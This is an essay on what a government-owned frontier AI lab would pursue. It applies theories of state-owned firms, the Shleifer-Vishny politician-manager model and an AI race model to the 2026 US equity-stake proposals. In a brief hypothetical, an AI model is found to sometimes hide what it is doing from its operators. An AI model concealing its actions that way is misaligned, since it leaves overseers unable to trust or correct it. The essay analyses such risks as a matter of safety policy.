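# Political objectives of state-owned firms and what a government AI lab would maximize

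## State-owned firms, government AI labs and three views of what they pursue

A state-owned firm is one whose controlling owner is a government, whatever its legal form. Governments own railways, oil companies, arms makers and many banks. *The effects of government ownership on bank lending* (Sapienza 2004) cites an average state share of about 42 percent of the banking industry worldwide in 1995. Economists disagree about what such firms pursue. Some see them as instruments of public welfare, others as a means for politicians to win votes and reward friends. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. If a government owned one of these labs, the same disagreement would apply to what it would tell the lab to achieve and where safety would rank among the lab's goals.

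As far as anyone outside government can tell, no state owns an AI lab at the very frontier, so the evidence has to come from theory, state-owned firms in other industries, and what governments already do about AI.

### What a government AI lab could look like

A government AI lab is an organization that develops frontier models, with a government making its main decisions as owner or operator. It could take several legal forms, which differ in who holds control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to decide what a firm does. Cash-flow rights are the claim to its profits and the duty to bear its losses. A shopkeeper who owns her shop has both, but in state-owned firms different parties usually hold them.

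| Form | Existing US example | Control rights | Cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | NASA | The president and the agency's head, within the budget that Congress votes | The treasury, and so taxpayers |
| National laboratory with a contractor as operator | Los Alamos | The Department of Energy sets mission and budget; the contractor hires the staff and runs daily work | The treasury pays the costs; the contractor earns a fee |
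| Government corporation | Tennessee Valley Authority | A board that the president nominates and the Senate confirms | The corporation lives on its own sales; the state owns what is left over |
| Private company with a state stake | Intel | Shareholders according to their votes, plus any veto the state has bargained for | Shareholders, the state among them, according to their holdings |

When a government agency runs an AI lab, officials choose its goals and taxpayers fund it, so the officials personally gain or lose almost no money from the results. If a contractor ran the lab, the government would decide what to build and by when, but the contractor would make the daily decisions about how carefully to build it. Decisions by either could lead to a safety failure.

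A state stake in a private company makes it a government AI lab only if the stake brings control. Five percent of the shares would give a government some money but very little say, while half the votes and half the board would give it substantial control. A government can also gain control without owning any shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a range of government involvement that starts with reporting duties, moves through official say over releases and classified development work, and ends with formal seizure. In its most likely American outcome, AI labs resemble the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, and government priority in a crisis. Such a company might still behave like a government lab in the decisions that matter most for safety.

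### Three views of what state-owned firms pursue

Sapienza sorts theories of state ownership into social, agency and political views. They disagree about where the money goes when a state-owned firm spends money that a profit-seeking firm would not have spent.

On the social view, governments create state-owned firms to correct market failures. A private bank ignores benefits to society that it cannot charge for, so a welfare-minded government sets up a bank to lend to worthwhile projects that cannot get funds elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a lab's model helps someone build a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who are neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders, so a private lab has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. On this view, a state lab would spend more on tests and safeguards. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May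 2026 for nationalizing parts of the industry partly on these grounds, with nuclear technology as their model. Khanna (2026) sets out their case in *Who should own AI?* before rejecting most of it.

The agency view assumes the same good intentions but attributes the problem to the managers. A state-owned firm has several goals, many of them hard to measure, so the state cannot tie managers' rewards closely to results. Some of the extra money then goes to slack, or to whatever helps the managers get their next job. An AI lab's owner can count model releases and benchmark scores but not the accidents that were prevented, so safety work seems easy to neglect. However, Sapienza notes, following the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, that weak incentives can be the right choice where quality matters. At an AI lab, a manager without stock options has less reason to rush a release.

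On the political view, politicians deliberately use state-owned firms to give jobs, cheap loans and contracts to the supporters who keep them in office. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave this idea its best-known formal model in 1994. A government AI lab would then put its data centre in a district the governing party needs, or move a launch to before an election. It would spend on safety to the extent that voters noticed and cared. Closer supervision of managers, the natural remedy on the agency view, would do little good and might do harm, since it would make the lab more obedient to the politicians who are misdirecting it.

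A state-owned firm's accounts cannot show which view is right. Low profits could mean that the firm serves the public, that its managers are idle, or that it is rewarding a party's allies. Sapienza found that Italian state banks charged lower interest where the party linked to the bank was stronger, a pattern that only the political view predicts. An equivalent test for an AI lab would be whether its priorities shift with the electoral calendar while the danger from its models stays the same.

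More than one of these views can explain why a state would seek national advantage, meaning a military, technological or economic lead over its rivals. Such a lead can protect the public from a hostile power, which makes it a legitimate welfare goal, but it can also bring a leader prestige. If a government lab raced ahead, that alone would not show which motive it had.

### Safety, security and what "ranking" means

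The difference between safety and security, which people often confuse, matters for a government lab. Safety means preventing accidents, loss of control over AI systems and severe harm to the public, for example by finding out whether a model deceives its operators. Security means protecting the technology from theft, sabotage and use by adversaries. It includes guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Security can help safety, since a stolen model may lose its safeguards. But a well-protected model can still be dangerous, and secrecy keeps out independent testers who might find a flaw.

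Governments have strong reasons to care about security because it protects national advantage. US policy openly pursues that advantage. As the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) recounts, the White House's AI plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance" and presents itself as the roadmap for winning it. The Cairo Review's essay objects that Anthropic, too, conflates the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that America should keep a decisive lead over China. The essay warns that Beijing could then read every safety standard as an attempt to exclude it, and that both governments could tie their labs more closely to the state.

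Nearly any official would say that safety and national advantage both matter. The two often do not conflict, since an army does not want a model that ignores orders. Which one an official ranks higher becomes clear only when they do conflict. Suppose a lab's testers discover that a finished model sometimes hides what it is doing. A fix will take three months, and the lab expects a rival to release an equally strong model in two. The owner must give up some of the lead or accept some of the risk.

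How much lead the owner would pay for a given cut in the chance of a serious accident is what "ranking" means. In symbols, if the owner values outcomes by a function $U(s,a)$, where $s$ stands for safety and $a$ for national advantage, the relevant quantity is

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s}{\partial U/\partial a},$$

the amount of advantage the owner would surrender for one more small unit of safety. This rate need not be constant. A country two years ahead loses little by waiting three months, while a country two weeks ahead may lose first place. So the same government, with the same values, could look careful in one year and reckless in the next. It also means that a statement of priorities is weak evidence about a lab, and a release that its owner actually delayed is much better evidence.

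### The proposals of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that the US government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. The idea had come from the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised it with the administration in early 2025, according to a person cited in a Miami Herald report. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", to which companies would donate shares and from which citizens would receive the proceeds. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) gives industry estimates that the stakes would be between 1 and 5 percent of each company.

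In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give as much, as Moon (2026) notes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake. He presented the offer as a way to share AI's gains with the public, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that he hoped to befriend Trump or secure government contracts.

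A stake of this size would not let the government run OpenAI, but it would make the government both the company's shareholder and its regulator. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that Washington would have a vested interest whenever it weighed limits on the release of an OpenAI model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, in a Miami Herald report, likewise fears a government more concerned with its investment than with the public interest. The temptation to protect the investment looks modest for the treasury, since $42.6 billion is under 1 percent of a year's federal revenue, but it could be stronger for politicians if the shares went into accounts whose balances voters can see.

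Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants something much closer to control. His bill of 18 June would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan congressional list, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but the same shares would fund the payments, so a commission that slowed the companies might reduce them. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the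 proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) argue for outright public ownership of both companies if there is a crash. They would turn the companies' research side into something like national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their computing as a public utility. They argue that without shareholders, the labs could serve democratic values and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, the goal of matching humans in all areas. This is the social view with very little allowance for the other two. Schneier and Sanders cite spaceflight and nuclear power as proof that public research works, but in both fields deadlines and military needs also competed with safety.

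Adam Thierer objects to every version of government ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls full ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes "soft", and argues that both would let officials choose which firms to support and which technical approaches go ahead. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. He is mainly concerned about lost innovation and competition, and does not settle how government ownership would affect safety. Khanna guesses that nationalized labs might produce safer AI, but would very likely produce slower and less capable AI, because bureaucracies favour caution. That reasoning is plausible for a licensing office, but far less obvious for a lab whose owner has announced that it is in a race.

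Little had come of the stake proposals by December 2026. In June, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted any shares to go into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. The administration had not decided, and executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake, according to The Next Web. On 1 November, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), which opposed the idea, still described Trump as interested.

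No agreement to give the federal government shares in a frontier lab had become public by early December. On 30 November, *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reported that SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, would give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account. This gift was the closest thing to such an agreement, but the shares go to children and give the government no claim on SpaceX's profits and no vote on what it builds.

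## The Shleifer-Vishny model of politicians and firms

In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), Shleifer and Vishny expressed the political view as a simple mathematical model to explain why state-owned firms in so many countries wasted money so openly. Britain kept very inefficient coal mines open. Italy's state steel company built a plant near Naples that employed people but never produced anything. In Greece, ordinary employees of state-owned firms, not only top managers, lost their jobs when the opposition won an election. The waste was too obvious to overlook, and a government that served the public would have stopped it. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that politicians kept it going because they gained from it.

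The Shleifer-Vishny model is simple enough to work through by hand. It also separates owning a firm from controlling it, whereas the 2026 proposals for AI companies tend to conflate the two.

### The bargain between politician and manager

A politician and a firm's manager bargain over what the firm does. The manager acts for the firm's private shareholders. The Treasury pays and receives money but makes no decisions.

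The politician wants the firm to hire $L$ more people than it needs. These people produce nothing, and the firm pays each of them a wage $w$. She gains because they vote for her or their union backs her, and $B(L)$ is the dollar value of that support.

Before hiring any of them, the firm makes a profit $\pi$. Private shareholders own a fraction $\alpha$ of its cash flow and the Treasury owns the rest, so $\alpha$ is close to 0 in a state-owned firm and close to 1 in a private one. To make the extra workers acceptable to the manager, the politician can have the Treasury pay the firm a subsidy $t$. As a shareholder the Treasury gets some of this back, but it also bears part of the extra wage bill through lower profits. Its net transfer to the firm is therefore

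$$T = t-(1-\alpha)(t-wL) = \alpha t+(1-\alpha)wL.$$

If the Treasury owns the whole firm, $T$ equals $wL$, because the subsidy returns to the Treasury and taxpayers pay the wages. If private shareholders own the whole firm, $T$ equals $t$.

The transfer has a political cost $C(T)$, because the finance ministry, the central bank or whoever speaks for taxpayers will resist it. This cost is generally smaller than $T$, since the politician is spending other people's money, and much of the waste in the model comes from that gap. Finally, the manager may pay the politician a bribe $b$, which is negative if the money goes the other way. The payoffs of the politician and the manager are

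$$U_P = B(L)-C(T)+b,$$

$$U_M = \alpha(\pi+t-wL)-b = \alpha\pi+T-wL-b.$$

The politician always decides the subsidy. Control rights over $L$ can belong to either of them, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

### What a controlling politician can extract

Suppose the politician controls $L$ as well as the subsidy, and nobody can pay bribes. She can then push the shareholders down to the point where they are barely willing to carry on, which is a payoff of zero in the model. This gives

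$$T = wL-\alpha\pi.$$

The shareholders' profit pays for some of the extra workers and the Treasury pays for the rest. She keeps adding workers until the support she gains from one more is worth exactly the political cost of finding that worker's wage:

$$B'(L) = wC'(T).$$

As a made-up example, let $B(L) = 5.5L - L^2/2$, $C(T) = T^2/20$ and $w = 1$. Each extra worker is worth less to the politician than the one before, and each extra dollar of subsidy is harder to get.

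In a pure state firm $\alpha = 0$, so $T = L$. The second condition becomes $5.5 - L = L/10$, which gives $L = 5$ and $T = 5$. (Strictly, $\alpha$ has to be slightly above 0, because a manager with no stake would not care about profits. Shleifer and Vishny reply that even he can turn profits into cars and housing for himself.)

If the same politician instead controls a private firm with a profit of 3.3, then $\alpha = 1$ and $T = L - 3.3$. The condition $5.5 - L = (L-3.3)/10$ gives $L = 5.3$ and $T = 2$. The private firm employs more unneeded workers than the state firm did, at less than half the cost to taxpayers, because it spends all of its shareholders' profit on wages. The politician's payoff rises from 13.75 to about 14.9.

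In Shleifer and Vishny's model, when a politician controls a firm, a larger private share of the cash flow leads to more unneeded workers and a smaller transfer (Proposition 4). A state firm's profit already belongs to the Treasury, so using it up hurts her politically, while a private firm's profit belongs to shareholders, who in this model cannot stop her. Politicians who control a firm therefore prefer its cash flow to be in private hands (Proposition 15). Shleifer and Vishny's example is Sweden, where politicians were content with heavily regulated private firms that provided social services to their employees.

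A politician who wanted a great deal from an AI lab might therefore leave it in private ownership and control it through regulation, contracts and security rules. The defence-industry arrangement that the Cairo Review's essay describes as most likely in America could work this way. By comparison, the 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered in 2026 would hardly matter. It would lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.95, and a politician in control in the example would ask for 5.29 workers instead of 5.3.

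Proposition 4 holds only if the firm has a profit. If a private lab loses 3.3 before anyone makes political demands on it, the politician has to cover that loss too, and the same equations give $L = 4.7$ and $T = 8$, so she gets less and pays more. Investors' money could substitute for profit at an unprofitable AI lab, but only until the investors realized where it was going.

A higher $L$ also does not always mean more harm to society. Shleifer and Vishny measure the social loss as $\mu L + \sigma T$, where $\mu$ is what an unneeded worker could have produced elsewhere and $\sigma$ is the damage from raising a dollar in tax. The controlled private firm in the example wastes 0.3 more workers than the state firm but saves 3 dollars of transfers, so it does less harm whenever $\sigma$ is more than a tenth of $\mu$. Proposition 4 does show that keeping a firm private does not protect it from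 political demands.

### Bribes and the irrelevance of ownership

With unlimited bribes, the politician and the manager can instead choose the $L$ and $T$ that maximize their combined payoff, and use bribes to divide it. They hire until $B'(L) = w$ and draw money from the Treasury until $C'(T) = 1$. In the example, this gives $L = 4.5$ and $T = 10$, whoever owns the firm and whoever controls it.

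Proposition 1 is the general result that, with bribes, neither $\alpha$ nor control over $L$ affects what the firm does. It is a version of the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely reach the same outcome whoever holds the rights initially. The politician could insist on 5.3 workers, but the last of them is worth only 0.2 to her and costs the firm 1, so the manager would rather pay her to drop the demand. Ownership and control affect only who pays the bribe and how large it is. If the two split the gains evenly, as Shleifer and Vishny assume, the manager pays her about 4.8 in the state firm and 7.0 in the controlled private firm. If he controls $L$ himself, she pays him about 2.1. Taxpayers lose in every case because they have no part in the bargain.

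Shleifer and Vishny do not think bribery is ever this easy. It is illegal in most countries, and no court will enforce the deal, so a politician can take the money and come back for more. They use the proposition as a benchmark to show that ownership matters only because something hinders side payments. They also conclude that bribes to politicians usually reduce overstaffing, though they see this as an argument against political control rather than for corruption.

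Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, tested a simplified version of the model on World Bank surveys covering firms in 105 countries. Their version assumes that the politician always has control, and it predicts that more state ownership should reduce bribes without changing what she demands of the firm. Each additional percent of state ownership was associated with about $125 less in bribes a year. That rate cannot hold all the way from private to full state ownership, because the average firm reported paying only $2,746. The pattern was strong only in Europe and Central Asia, and it disappeared when Billon and Gillanders measured bribes as a share of sales. Firms with more state ownership were also slightly less likely to call corruption a serious obstacle, although the theory predicts no difference. These results give the model patchy support, and they are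 more about how politicians get paid than about what they want from firms.

Even where bribery is rare, a lab could still offer a politician legal favours. In his 1998 essay *State versus Private Ownership*, Shleifer mentions campaign contributions alongside bribes as things politicians accept in exchange for contracts. The more easily a lab's executives can trade such favours, the less it matters who owns the lab.

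### Four kinds of firm

There are two possible holders of control and two possible owners of the cash flow, which makes four kinds of firm. In a corporatized firm, managers run the firm independently while the Treasury keeps the profits. The table shows the example's outcome for each kind of firm when there are no bribes.

| Kind of firm | Control over $L$ | Cash flow | $L$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
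| State | Politician | Treasury | 5 | 5 |
| Regulated | Politician | Private shareholders | 5.3 | 2 |
| Corporatized | Manager | Treasury | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Private | Manager | Private shareholders | 4.4 | 11.4 |

A manager with control can refuse to hire unneeded workers, so the politician has to buy his agreement with subsidies. The politician ends up with fewer workers and pays much more for them. Shleifer and Vishny think this may have happened in Russia in the late 1980s, when managers took control of their firms and subsidies went up.

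The last two rows are identical, even though privatization seems to change how firms behave. To explain this change, Shleifer and Vishny add a "decency constraint," under which voters will not tolerate open subsidies to a firm whose owners are already rich. The politician then has nothing to offer the manager of a very profitable private firm. Without bribes, the manager hires no unneeded workers and $L$ falls to zero.

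The AI proposals of 2026 fit this scheme fairly well. A lab inside a government agency would be a state firm, while a government corporation with a truly independent board would be a corporatized one. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) describes the US government's existing stakes in Intel and IBM as precedents for AI, and those stakes mainly change cash-flow rights. Senator Sanders's plan would change control as well as cash-flow rights, since it would give a public commission votes on company decisions and cut $\alpha$ to about 0.5. If the commission did whatever the politician wanted, $L$ would be 5.15 and $T$ would be 3.5 in the example. If it resisted her, the lab would be closer to a corporatized firm.

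In practice, control of a firm is usually a matter of degree. Shleifer and Vishny point out that politicians always have some control over a private firm, because they can give or withhold government contracts. An AI company that sells to the army would be somewhere between a private firm and a regulated one, even if the state owned none of it.

### Soft budgets and the wish to keep control

Subsidies like $t$ are a form of what the economist János Kornai (1979) called a soft budget constraint. A firm has one when its managers can overspend because they expect the government to cover the losses. Kornai was writing about centrally planned economies, but economists later found soft budget constraints in many other economies. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) surveys the subject.

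The standard explanation, from Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin, does not assume that politicians are selfish. A government cannot tell good projects from bad ones at the start. Once it has spent half the money on a bad project, finishing may be worth more than the remaining cost, so it pays again. Applicants know this and propose bad projects. A government that had paid for a data centre and half of a training run could easily be in this position.

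Robinson and Torvik (2009), in *A political economy theory of the soft budget constraint*, argue that politicians may want soft budgets. Voters have little reason to believe a promise of future favours. But if a politician starts a loss-making project among her own supporters, and she would later find it worthwhile to rescue the project while her opponent would not, the supporters have a strong reason to keep her in office. A sound project would not give them the same reason, because any successor would keep it going. Robinson and Torvik cite a study of Kenya, where the share of road spending going to President Daniel arap Moi's home base rose from 32 to 67 percent within six years of his replacing Jomo Kenyatta, while the share going to Kenyatta's base fell from 44 to 16 percent.

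A soft budget could affect safety at a government AI lab in two opposite ways. The lab would have less need to rush out a product to pay its bills. But its survival would depend on the politicians who kept funding it, and if only one party was willing to, its staff would have good reason to give that party's leaders whatever they wanted before the next election.

Shleifer and Vishny's Proposition 13 is that politicians always prefer to control a firm themselves. This helps explain why governments so often nationalize firms that are losing money. Such a firm may be worthless to its shareholders but still valuable to a politician who can win its employees' votes. Britain's Labour government, for example, took over many bankrupt industries in the 1960s. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic in a market crash, which is also when politicians with less public-spirited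 reasons would find a takeover most attractive.

Independence from politicians can make state ownership less durable. France's strong civil service stopped each new government from using state-owned firms for its own purposes. Shleifer and Vishny think this is partly why conservative French governments were willing to sell them. Greek politicians could replace almost everyone in a state-owned firm, and few of them talked about privatization. By the same reasoning, a government AI lab independent enough to put safety first would be of little political use to the people who renew its budget.

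In his 1998 essay, Shleifer treats politicians' goals as "the principal case for privatization". He argues that a social goal alone does not justify state ownership, because a government that knows what it wants can write it into a contract or a regulation. For example, a government could require a lab to run certain tests before releasing a model.

Shleifer makes an exception for a government that does not know in advance what it will want, as in a war. Ownership then lets it change its orders without paying a contractor for the change. AI safety is somewhat like this, since nobody can list today all the tests that a future model will need. But Shleifer limits the exception to cases where innovation is not crucial, which rules out most of what a frontier lab does. The freedom to change orders would also help a politician who wanted the lab to drop a test as much as one who wanted to add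 it.

### What a politician might want from an AI lab

A government would have trouble hiding thousands of unneeded workers in an AI lab, but the model also works if $L$ is something other than employment. Shleifer and Vishny note that it could be cheap food for city dwellers, or even something good for society, such as low pollution. For an AI lab, the most likely candidates are sites and contracts, a visible lead over other countries, and military capability.

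Choices of sites and contracts are closest to the original idea. Shleifer and Vishny report that Italian governments told state firms to build in the south, where the ruling Christian Democrats had their strongest support, and that Renault and Airbus chose locations to please politicians. For a lab's data centre, $w$ would be the extra cost of the chosen site over the best available one.

Shleifer and Vishny's nearest example of a visible lead is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that French politicians preferred to a jet with a wider market. The smooth curve in the worked example fits a visible lead badly. A politician may gain a great deal from being first and almost nothing from being a close second, so $B(L)$ would jump at the point where the lab overtakes its rival. A politician whose lab was just short of that point would push very hard, but one whose lab was hopelessly behind might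 not bother.

The value of military capability does not depend on votes. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that $B(L)$ is close to zero in a perfectly secure dictatorship, where the ruler does not need to win support by providing jobs. The benefit of weapons to such a ruler cannot be close to zero, and their own examples include Soviet communists who told factories to make arms instead of consumer goods. Even for patronage, Robinson and Torvik reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, dictators who are less likely to lose power make more use of soft budgets. This gives little reason to think that an authoritarian government would ask less of its AI lab than a democratic one would.

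Proposition 9 covers the case where a politician comes to value $L$ more. Suppose that news of a rival's progress raises the value of the first unit of $L$ from 5.5 to 6.6. In a state lab, both $L$ and $T$ then rise from 5 to 6. Resistance to spending lowers $L$ (Proposition 10). If every transfer met ten times as much political resistance, $L$ would fall from 5 to 2.75. A secret budget could remove much of that resistance, since taxpayers cannot object to spending they never hear about.

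Safety could also take the place of $L$. A politician who valued it highly could use her control to make a lab do more testing than its shareholders would like. By Proposition 4, she could still get more safety from a profitable private lab that she controlled than from a state-owned one, at a lower cost to taxpayers. Control gives a politician more of whatever she values, so its effect depends on her goals. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that they assume these goals instead of deriving them from a model of politics.

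The model also has only one political good, and the only cost it includes is money. A lab that works on capability uses researchers and computing power that could have gone to safety. Explaining how a politician would divide them requires a different model that includes a rival and an election.

### Is national advantage only a transfer?

Shleifer and Vishny assume that political benefits are worth nothing to society. If a politician hires her supporters, she gains votes that another politician would otherwise have had, and the public is no better off. The best outcome in their model is therefore $L = T = 0$.

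This is reasonable for unneeded jobs and for a data centre in the wrong place. It is much less reasonable for a lead in AI that helps a country defend itself, because spending nothing on it would be a mistake. Prestige is in between, since people may enjoy their country's success even if it makes them no safer.

A small extension of the model shows how much this objection matters. Suppose that a fraction $\theta$ of $B(L)$ is a genuine gain to citizens. Suppose also that each unit of $L$ uses up resources worth 0.8 elsewhere, and that each dollar of tax does 0.3 of damage. In a state lab, where $T = L$, the best level for citizens satisfies

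$$\theta(5.5-L) = 1.1.$$

If all of the benefit is real, citizens would want $L = 4.4$. If half of it is real, they would want $L = 3.3$, and if only a fifth is real, they would want $L = 0$. The politician chooses $L = 5$ in all three cases. At that level, an extra unit costs society 1.1 but her only 0.5, because she is spending public money.

So a politician can want national advantage for good reasons and still spend too much on it. How much she overspends depends on $\theta$, which nobody can measure, and which a politician seeking a larger budget would always describe as high. She may also spend too little on military research that yields benefits only after she has left office.

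Shleifer and Vishny's assumption becomes more plausible again for the world as a whole. A lead is relative, so one country's gain in position is another's loss, just as one politician's extra votes come from her opponent. Two governments could each spend heavily to get ahead and end up level, though a model that cures diseases or makes weapons more reliable would still be a real gain.

### How much do politicians know about research?

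The agency view assumes that politicians are poorly informed. Shleifer and Vishny find this unconvincing for coal mines, where everyone knows which pits lose money, but plausible for new and uncertain projects such as research and development, where the politician who pays for the research does not know what it should cost. A frontier AI lab is such a project, and its owner would know no more about the risks than about the costs.

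Politics has affected public research, however. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied American programmes to develop commercial technology. Only one of the book's six projects, NASA's communications satellite, was worth its cost, as Linda Cohen agreed in an interview with Michaud (*LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the book's conclusion that political forces had kept the United States from ever having an effective, coherent programme of commercial research. The sample is small and includes no weapons projects, but it makes it hard to argue that politicians leave research alone because they do not understand it.

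Politicians can see a government AI lab's releases more easily than its dangers, so they could push for an early release without deciding that the lead it gave the lab was worth the risk. The lab's managers would know more about the dangers, but they would have reason to play them down if their budget depended on the release.

Independent testing might persuade such a politician to delay a dangerous AI system, but it would not persuade the politician in Shleifer and Vishny's model, who already knows what her demands cost.

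## How rivals and elections would weight safety in a politician's choice

A toy model can show how a politician who controls an AI lab would divide its effort between making AI systems more capable and making them safer. The toy model is not from a published paper, and its numbers are made up only to show which quantities matter.

Suppose the lab has one unit of effort and spends $x$ of it on capability and $s = 1-x$ on safety. The politician picks the split that maximizes

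$$a\ln x + qh\ln s.$$

Here $a$ is the value she places on national advantage, $h$ is the harm from an accident, and $q$ is the share of that harm for which she expects voters to blame her. The logarithms make each extra bit of effort worth less than the one before. She does best when a little more effort would be worth the same to her in either use, so $a/x = qh/s$, which gives

$$s = \frac{qh}{a+qh}.$$

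If $a$ and $h$ both equal 1 and she expects to take all the blame, half of the lab's effort goes into safety. If she expects only a fifth of the blame, safety's share of effort falls to 1/6. If news of a rival's progress then raises $a$ to 2, safety's share falls to 1/11. The models are equally dangerous in all three cases. Safety's share depends only on the ratio $qh/a$, so halving the blame she expects has the same effect as doubling the value of winning.

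The toy model is probably too optimistic about the worst case. Since $\ln s$ falls without limit as $s$ approaches zero, the politician in the model always leaves some effort for safety, but a real one could close the safety team. The model may also exaggerate the conflict, because every hour spent on safety in it is lost to capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety affects the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That is plausible for routine tests, but less so when a lab has to hold back a finished model for three months and a rival is two months behind.

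### How a race lowers safety

Rivals affect $a$. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects the care AI developers take. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c-s$, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

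Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, so nobody minds who wins when $e=0$, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when $e=1$. $\mu$ determines how much skill matters. When it is small, the teams are about equally capable, and cutting corners decides the race.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have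 won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at $s=1$ if this comes to more than 1. Below that ceiling, twice as many teams means half as much safety, and so does twice as much enmity.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is $s$, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below $s-\Delta$, so winning would be worth at most $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, and the leader can choose that level without losing its lead. At full enmity ($e=1$), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 allows complete safety.

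There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. The formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu=2$:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |

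These are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and one kind of accident, and nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for any real lab. The direction of each effect is more useful. Fewer teams and less enmity nearly always reduce the danger. Knowing more about where the teams stand increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know must also consider all the cases in which cutting corners would make no difference. This is a problem for a government AI lab, because its owner can use intelligence agencies to learn how far its rivals have got.

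### What a merger of domestic labs would change

Suppose four American labs and one Chinese lab are in the race, and the US government merges the American ones into a single state lab, cutting the number of teams from five to two. With full enmity and public capabilities, the chance of disaster in the table falls from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

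However, their model unrealistically gives every pair of teams the same enmity. An American lab would presumably rather lose to another American lab than to a Chinese one, so the merger removes the friendliest rivalries and leaves the most hostile one. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, safety depends only on the product $en$, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as careful as two teams with an enmity of 1. If merging the labs turned a commercial contest into a contest between two states, the increase in enmity could cancel the merger's whole benefit.

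A merger can raise the chance of disaster even if enmity stays the same. This can happen when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. With $\mu=4$ and $e=0.5$, the chance of disaster is about 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. The difference is small, but it shows that the usual argument for merging depends on how much the labs know.

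The merged lab might also be further ahead, since it would have the staff and computers of all four labs. In the model with public capabilities, a larger lead $\Delta$ directly increases safety. The main dispute about a national project is whether it would create such a lead and whether its owner would use it to improve safety.

### Would one national project have more room for safety?

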